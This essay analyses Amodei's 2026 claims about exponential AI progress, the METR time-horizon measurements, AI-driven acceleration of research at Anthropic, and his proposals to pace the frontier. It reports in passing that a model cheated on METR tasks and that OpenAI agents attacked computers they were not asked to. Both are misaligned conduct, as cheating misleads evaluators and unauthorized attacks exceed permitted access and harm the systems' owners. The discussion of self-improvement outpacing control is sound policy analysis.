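Many experts also disagree with Amodei, which weakens his complaint. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all their non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039. These experts pay attention to AI and still expect AGI much later than Amodei does. A member of the public who thinks AGI is decades away may be wrong, but many experts share that view.

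Amodei could point to how little the public changed its mind. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked the same people how much AI would matter by 2040, using Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, but the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

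People may also accept that AI is improving quickly without expecting upheaval. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year. That is half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecast and far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei considers possible.

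Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, not of how soon such AI would arrive. If the public thinks the same way, better information about the pace of progress won't be enough to make people drop the old political issues. They would also need a reason to believe that very capable AI will change their lives.

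### What changed during 2026

By June, Amodei had largely dropped the claim that nobody was paying attention. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described "a remarkable public backlash against unregulated approaches to AI" and said policymakers were unusually open to action. He compared them to a waking Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. He still complained that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

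He credited this change largely to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the general public. In his view, it proved that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. After a demonstration like this, people can react to what a model has already done instead of having to extrapolate.

The pace of progress was only one source of the public anger. People were also angry about data centers, which they feared would raise their electricity bills. Amodei thought AI companies should pay for any increases, but he saw the data centers mainly as "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". The polls on jobs fit that interpretation, though it may underrate how much the bills themselves matter to people. Someone can oppose a data center because of its effect on power prices without having an opinion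 about how capable AI will be in two years.

Some of the hostility to AI also turned violent. Axios reported that attackers had targeted the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twice in one week in April. Police charged a 20-year-old man with firebombing the house, and his manifesto named AI executives as targets. Resentment of AI had spread faster than understanding of it. In the same column, Axios still described AI as "something understood by very few, especially those in power".

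Amodei said in February that the average person had no idea. That is hard to reconcile with his June essay, where he wrote that people were worried about AI "because they correctly perceive that its risks are real". Mythos may explain part of the difference, but in February most Americans already expected AI to cut jobs. The bigger change seems to have been in politics, where officials had begun to respond to a worry the public already had.

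The clearest recognition of the pace came from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that their employers believed they "could be close to automating AI research". They warned that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support work on ways to pace it. The signers, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were concerned with the speed of AI development itself, not with jobs or bills.

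The statement is a partial answer to Amodei's complaint about people "within the bubble". It doesn't show that the public had noticed, since the signers build AI for a living. Even they hadn't found it easy to keep up with AI progress. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote in a comment alongside the statement that its speed had surprised her "again and again", however often she revised her predictions.

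### Does the warning serve Anthropic?

Critics see a commercial motive in Amodei's urgency, since people will value AI companies more highly if they believe that AI will soon match the best human experts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The blogger Rod Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that Anthropic already had a marketing department, called "existential risk".

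Both were responding to Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, but Kamath had put a version of the charge to him in February, asking whether his display of humility was just something company leaders have to do. "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest," Amodei replied. Kamath then suggested that regulation would protect established companies from newcomers. Amodei answered that California's SB 53, a transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore applied only to Anthropic and three or four others. This is a good answer, at least for that law.

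His broader claim is only half right, because he was delivering two messages. One was that AI could be dangerous, which may well put off customers and invite regulation. Others in the industry seem to think it does, since Amodei wrote in June that it had become popular there to say AI needed "better marketing". "We are near the end of the exponential" was part of the other message, that AI would soon be enormously capable, which investors would like to hear.

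In Amodei's defense, he often gives modest figures where larger ones would sell better, which he probably wouldn't do if he were trying to inflate his company's value at every opportunity. For example, he put the speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. He was also cautious about AGI, his company's revenue growth and how much compute to buy.

However, the gain of 15 to 20 percent was a stronger claim for the product than it sounds. Patel brought up a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20 percent less done. Amodei defended his figure by saying that commercial pressure left Anthropic "zero time for feeling like we're productive when we're not". Modest figures about the present can also make bold forecasts, such as trillions of dollars in industry revenue before 2030, more believable to investors,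 who are paying for future results.

So the modest figures are good evidence that Amodei doesn't exaggerate everything, but they can't show that his forecasts are disinterested. He may also believe them sincerely and still benefit from them. Trent mentions an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned that September and said that the people building these systems earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent treats this as part of Anthropic's sales pitch, but Coxon was unlikely to be promoting a company he had just quit.

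## Has AI progress slowed since February 2026?

None of the main measures of AI ability shows a slowdown since Amodei spoke to Patel. At Anthropic, progress on well-defined tasks has probably sped up. There is much less evidence about work that requires judgment. Models remain weaker at it, and nobody has tracked their progress on it for long.

### Slowing, steady growth and acceleration

People who argue about the pace of AI often mistake steady exponential growth for acceleration, and a lack of acceleration for a slowdown. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and double every six months for the first year, after which their doubling times differ.

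| | Slowing | Steady exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| After year 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After year 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| After year 3 | 11.3 | 64 | 512 |
| Doubling time in each year | 6, 12, 24 months | 6, 6, 6 months | 6, 4, 3 months |

The steady quantity multiplies by four every year, gaining 3 in its first year, 12 in its second and 48 in its third. Its growth rate is constant, so it grows exponentially without accelerating, even though it seems to shoot upward on an ordinary graph. The slowing quantity also gains more in its second year than in its first, while its growth rate falls. The doubling time is therefore a good guide to whether growth has sped up or slowed, unlike the size of the gains.

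A total can also accelerate when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the total's growth rate moved toward Anthropic's. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

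### Task time horizons

METR explains how it measures time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve gives the chance of success as

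P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The horizon therefore measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

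The horizon's growth rate had already risen before 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. More recently it has doubled every four months, or grown eightfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress on several measures, including METR's, clearly accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. By the time of the interview, the relevant question was whether this faster pace would last.

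At first the pace of progress seemed to be rising further. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described a forecast she made in January, before joining METR, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her own median guess to 24. In February, Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after the five-hour model, reached about 12 hours. By early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

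She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only guessed how long a person would need. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, its measured horizon depends on a handful of them. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to methodological choices. Correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but affected older ones less. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

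The problem was worst for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). These figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. The old task set could no longer show whether progress had slowed, because someone could use the lower figure to argue that the best models had not improved since February, while the higher one implied a more than twentyfold improvement.

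METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and reported that these abilities had also become harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. They did worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

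Those failures matter because choosing a good evaluation resembles choosing a good research direction. But they don't show that progress has slowed. Models can improve without it showing on a test where they all score zero, just as on one where they all score 100, and METR has only just begun to set tasks like these.

### How solid is the trend?

METR's human timings are rough, so critics have reason to doubt any particular horizon, but the doubling time is more reliable. An error that inflates every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast the horizons double. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of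 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. It could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possibility that the public data could not test.

More fundamentally, Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked. But it explains little of the growth since GPT-5, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes, and beyond that point difficulty rises with human time roughly as METR assumes.

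*WeirdML Time Horizons* measures horizons on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a similar pace. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. GPT-5's horizon was 14.5 hours on this benchmark, more than six times METR's figure for the same model. The length of a horizon therefore depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it, but its growth rate seems to depend on them less.

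The trend still doesn't measure how much of people's work AI can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so its human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the chart as if it showed AI about to replace a large part of the office workforce. The chart shows rapid progress at one kind of work, which includes much of the work of building AI.

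### Other measures

**The Epoch Capabilities Index.** Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical model estimates how able each AI system is and how hard each benchmark is, so that systems that never took the same test can still be compared. In simplified form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the system's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a a constant for each benchmark. Easy tests stop providing much information as systems master them, but harder ones can take over. The index can therefore keep measuring progress for as long as someone writes harder tests.

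Steady progress on this scale adds the same number of points every year, so a larger yearly gain means that progress has accelerated. The index rose faster after the reasoning models of 2024 came out. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that such a scale can show acceleration at all. He argues, in effect, that one extra degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody knows whether one extra point of AI ability is always the same improvement. Suppose one scale gives four successive models 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and another gives them 1, 4, 9 and 16. Both put the models in the same order, but only the second shows progress speeding up. This objection is sound for claims about intelligence in general, but it has less force against claims about a quantity with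 its own unit, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish.

The **Remote Labor Index** gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The odds of success, which unlike a percentage have no ceiling, rose about 27-fold, from 1:39 to roughly 7:10. That is hard to reconcile with a slowdown, but two results can't show whether progress between them was steady or accelerating. The other leading models in Anthropic's comparison scored only about 21 percent, and a client would still reject most of Fable 5.2's work.

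Another gain as large as the one Amodei cited in February would push scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, past 100 percent. Scores must now rise more slowly, regardless of how models' ability to use a computer changes.

**Open problems in mathematics.** In December 2026, djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. These problems have a great advantage over a benchmark because nobody wrote them to suit AI, and the best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of them. The count is still a poor measure of the *rate* of progress. If many problems are similarly difficult, steadily improving models will become able to solve them at almost the same time. The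 count also depends on when companies chose to aim their models at mathematics and how much computing power they used.

### The dispute over Amodei's June essay

In his June essay on AI policy, Amodei wrote that the scaling laws had "over a decade of empirical evidence behind them". Mashable (2026) responded with an article headlined *Anthropic CEO says AI growth is exponential. Anthropic research says otherwise*, which compared the essay with Anthropic's system cards, the company's reports on its models' abilities and risks. In one, Anthropic said it had not found a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress.

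That finding, which Lin also set against the essay, is compatible with exponential growth because it concerns a change in the growth rate. Anthropic was looking for a lasting doubling in the pace of progress, caused by AI. In the table above, the steady quantity grows 64-fold in three years and would fail this test every year. The accelerating one would pass only in its third year, when its doubling time has fallen from six months to three, and then only if AI was responsible. A company could improve its models 1.8 times as fast as before and still truthfully report no doubling.

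Anthropic checked whether the pace of progress had doubled because its safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a danger sign, since people might lose the ability to keep up with the models they were building. The system card reported that this acceleration had not happened yet. Mashable treated the lack of a doubling as if it meant that progress had fallen below its old pace.

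Amodei was open to criticism, but not on this point. He loosely claimed that scaling laws predict exponential gains in ability, which is wrong if taken literally because results rise log-linearly. His "decade of evidence" makes sense only if it includes his early observations at Baidu, since the paper that made scaling laws famous came out in 2020. His main illustration was that in four years models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is a large change, but it doesn't show whether the growth was exponential. Mashable could fairly have asked which measured quantity was growing exponentially.

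The Mashable article ended with Gary Marcus's 2022 warning about diminishing returns. Marcus saw "serious holes in the scaling argument" and cited research on GPT-3 in which larger models did not reliably improve on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Mashable said events had since vindicated him, especially the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed users who had hoped for superintelligence. It suggested that evidence of exponential growth since then would be hard to find.

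METR had already published horizons of under two and a half hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came six months later. Even the bottom of the Opus 4.6 confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was more than double GPT-5's figure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traced the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a more than thousandfold increase since the year Marcus wrote.

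Marcus was right about some things. Each further gain does take more computing power, as Amodei accepts. The faster progress after 2024 also came with a new kind of training, in step-by-step reasoning, so anyone who thought that larger models and more text would be enough has to explain why companies added it. Amodei counts this training as another kind of scaling, though a critic could call it a fix for the older approach. Time horizons also don't measure truthfulness. But Marcus's suggestion that the field was running out of room to improve has held up poorly, especially in reasoning, where models have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

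### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The speed-up of 15 to 20 percent that Amodei reported in February was his own estimate. Patel countered it with a METR experiment from early 2025, in which developers felt faster with AI but were slower. For each task, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers working on their own projects could use AI.

In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up that used newer AI tools and included some of the original developers. The table shows its estimates, with time per task converted into speed in the last column.

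| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 study | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Follow-up, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include no effect. METR nevertheless thought that AI had probably begun to speed developers up by more than the experiment could detect, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the results. Someone who expects AI to save a whole day on a task has good reason not to submit it to an experiment where they might have to do it without AI. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, so the fairest way to measure the effect stops working when the effect becomes large.

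Surveys avoid the problem but rely on people's impressions, which the 2025 study showed to be unreliable. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Their median estimate of the gain in speed was threefold. METR doubted that the gains were so large. The same month, METR criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. It said that the small sample and the framing of the questions made the survey of little use as evidence about risk.

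Anthropic then published a more concrete figure. In the second quarter of 2026, it produced about eight times as much code as before. Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this might imply for research as a whole. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that output depends on code and other work according to the standard economic formula

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

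If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.83 times.

Kwa's argument also covers the possibility that the other work is a strict bottleneck, so that extra code is useless without more ideas and decisions to go with it. If every unit of code needed a fixed amount of other work, researchers freed from coding entirely could double the time they spent on that other work, and useful code could only double. An eightfold increase rules out such a strict bottleneck only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a big assumption. One commenter said that AI let his team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

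By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. A confidential version of its Risk Report was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

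The most thorough estimate came out on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

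- On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9.
- With every developer's models included, the estimate fell to 1.4.

The last figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and that other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

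On these numbers, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Under the rule from the forecasting discussion, S = 1 / (1 − p), AI would produce that speedup by doing about 42 percent of the work instantly. Amodei's February figure of 1.2 corresponds to roughly 15 percent. The comparison is crude, because he was estimating the company's productivity and METR was measuring the improvement of the company's models. But it shows that a jump from 1.2 to 1.7 in eight months wouldn't require AI to do most of the work.

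The result also bears on the June dispute. Progress at close to twice the old pace is acceleration in the strict sense, which Anthropic had not found in its system card. Whether it amounts to an "AI-attributable" doubling depends on how much of it came from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

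Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. The result also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. He adds that estimates in Anthropic's system cards had been climbing before METR reported, from at least 1.5 to about 1.7, so the figure of 1.9 followed an earlier rise.

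### Does extending the curve prove anything?

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have called it misguided to use METR's chart to predict what future AI will be able to do. Behind their criticism is the old objection that a curve can fit past data without explaining the trend, and that without an explanation there is no reason to expect the trend to continue. As the worked example showed, early data can't even distinguish unlimited doubling from an S-curve.

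Forecasters can defend extrapolation by pointing to its past success. Cotra's forecast for 2026 went wrong because she stayed close to the trend and models then improved faster. But relying on that success also assumes that a past trend will continue, which is the step Marcus and Davis reject.

The better reply is to explain what causes the progress. Companies multiply their spending on compute every year, improve their methods and train models on more kinds of tasks, and experiments have repeatedly shown that each of these makes models better. Progress from these causes can be expected to continue until something stops it, most likely a shortage of money, chips, electricity or good training tasks. Anyone who predicts that the curve will flatten next year should also say which of these will run short.

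The causes of recent progress may also give a reason to expect a slowdown. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training budgets, so companies could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If this is right, the extra speed that came with reasoning models should fade in 2026 or 2027 unless something replaces it. The measurements from autumn 2026 don't show this, and METR's report suggests that AI's own contribution to research may be the replacement.

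Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm. It therefore explains continued progress in code and mathematics well, but progress in choosing what to research less well. Anyone who uses METR's curve to forecast progress in all intellectual work is assuming, as Amodei does, that skill in code and mathematics carries over to choosing what to research.

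*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks AI's contribution to its own development into three steps: more capable models supply more research labor, more labor produces more research, and more research produces more capable models. METR's findings convinced Davidson that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. They also count against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, because a large one has already occurred. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some new methods may work only at scales that today's computers can't reach. Davidson therefore expects fully automated AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating once it arrives.

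## Why did Amodei later ask for AI development to slow down?

On 12 September 2026, seven months after the Patel interview, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted companies and governments to set a limit because he didn't expect a shortage of money, chips, data or ideas to impose one in time. This is close to the opposite of forecasting that progress will fade because one of these will soon run short, though anyone who had taken "near the end of the exponential" as that forecast may have thought the essay was repeating it.

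Amodei can ask for AI development to slow down and still believe that progress will fade one day. He expects spending on compute to level off after the country of geniuses arrives. But if he thought progress would fade *before* AI became dangerous, he would have little reason to ask for it to slow down. His request therefore conflicts only with a belief that progress will fade soon, which is what people thought he was predicting in February.

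A slowdown that companies chose would look the same on a chart as one caused by a lack of chips, because both would lengthen the doubling time. If companies do choose to wait, slower progress in 2027 won't show that the people who expected an S-curve were right. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts allow for this by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### The September essay

Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the essay came days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety. Amodei gave two other reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. METR's later measurements support this, at least for Anthropic. He warned that such recursive self-improvement could outpace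 people's ability to understand and control the systems, and said companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The second was a July security incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers they had not been asked to attack. He feared that more capable agents could do the same on a far larger scale within 6 to 12 months.

He also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023, when others first proposed one. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time, because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He wrote that today's models, by contrast, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He believed that an extra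 year or two before models reached "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI systems safer.

On this argument, the best time to slow down is late, when the models are advanced enough to be worth studying but not yet too dangerous to study. Amodei's belief that AI was near the level of the best human experts is therefore part of his case for slowing it. The argument is less convincing as a reason not to slow down in 2023, because he says that slowing down would also give society more time to debate how to use AI, and people could have used that time then too.

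His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators such as METR work inside each leading AI company with the access of an employee. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
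2. **Democratic coordination.** AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

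Embedded evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves. Their main use is to let rivals and governments check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, and Anthropic had not yet promised any particular pace. Amodei also said he did not want companies to stop training models. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote. Exponential growth can remain fast even after it slows. A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, and if companies stretched the doubling time to nine months, it would still grow about 2.5-fold.

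### The CBS interview

The same weekend, Amodei spoke to Jo Ling Kent of CBS News at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. As The News International reported, he counted off the doublings from one to 32. He saw no cause for immediate panic, but called the growth "a warning sign that we need to slow down". He said Anthropic would keep releasing models but would test them more rigorously. He was uneasy that private companies were doing this research at all, and suggested that democratic countries might govern it jointly. He said the hardest question was whether the United States should slow down if China didn't. He cited Cold War nuclear weapons agreements as an imperfect precedent, but had little hope of repeating them.

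He also admitted that he hadn't fully grasped what exponential growth would feel like once it arrived. CBS News used a stronger version for its video, saying that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. These are different admissions, because someone can predict the growth correctly and still be unprepared for living through it.

The doublings he counted illustrate steady exponential growth. In the essay, however, Amodei claimed that the growth rate had risen, which would look more like 1, 2, 4, 12, 48. That acceleration can explain why he wanted a slowdown in September but had not asked Patel's listeners for one in February, whereas steady exponential growth can't, because he had known about it for a decade.

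In February, he had said that the technology had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he was surprised the public hadn't noticed. By September, he said something else had surprised him. He also blamed the industry for some of the public's ignorance, saying in the interview broadcast on CBS's *Sunday Morning* that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

His view of the technology had changed less than his tone. In his January essay, he wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously. If self-improvement was starting by the summer, that was early but not far outside his forecast. The speed of the change fits less well with the "soft, smooth exponentials" he had described to Patel, when he estimated the effect of coding models on Anthropic's work at only 15 to 20 percent.

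In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) had already reported that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. The employees' letter in July asked for government help with pacing, and Amodei later used its phrase. By September, he thought the condition Anthropic had described in June was starting to be met.

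All this fits the view that in February he meant AI was approaching a landmark. He wanted more time before models reached a critical level, so he evidently thought they would reach it. He also described his change of mind as a new conviction that the risks called for "even more prudence". If he had been predicting in February that progress would fade, he would have needed to change his mind about that more basic question too.

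But Amodei's call for a slowdown in September can't prove what he meant in February. By his own account, progress sped up between the two statements, so someone who had expected AI to stall could have changed their mind after seeing the summer's results and asked for a slowdown. The evidence that Amodei didn't expect a stall is in the February transcript, where he said that the exponential would continue.

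### What he proposed in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He again rejected a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this was possible.

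The law he outlined would require the leading AI companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. After training a much stronger model, a company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei calls this waiting period a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement".

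Anthropic adopted a shorter version voluntarily. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

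The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14 days absurdly short. In September, he had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He said Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. After the second essay, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed Amodei's reduced speed in the comparison from 50 to 85.

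The delay can be estimated. Suppose that each new model makes research s times as fast as the model before it did. During a wait of w days, the company does w days of work with the old model. With the new one, it would have done the same work in w/s days. The wait therefore costs

delay = w · (1 − 1/s)

Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. The table gives the total delay over those six generations.

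| Wait after each model | Research 1.2 times as fast | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 42 days | 67 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 180 days | 288 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 270 days | 432 days |

In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Gaining even one year would require the longest wait and very large gains from every new model. Häggström is right that the voluntary version falls far short. Even if each model doubled the speed of research, six 14-day waits would together add no more time than the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model.

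The formula also shows that the wait delays a company very little while new models add little to its research, and that the delay approaches the full length of the wait as they add more. The merit of this design is that it slows recursive self-improvement most when that process is strongest, and barely slows ordinary progress. Amodei presented the 14 days as an experiment and a "first small step". The estimate leaves out any time that testing, audits or a blocked training run would add.

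### Support from rivals

Other AI leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, backed the September call within days (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). They know their companies' unreleased results, and their support suggests that they didn't expect progress to slow on its own either.

This is weaker evidence about whether anyone will slow down. Each of these companies would benefit if its rivals waited and lose ground if it waited alone, so a leader can sincerely support a joint slowdown and still race until there is one. Amodei's plan is meant to address this problem. He wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

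### "Regulatory capture"

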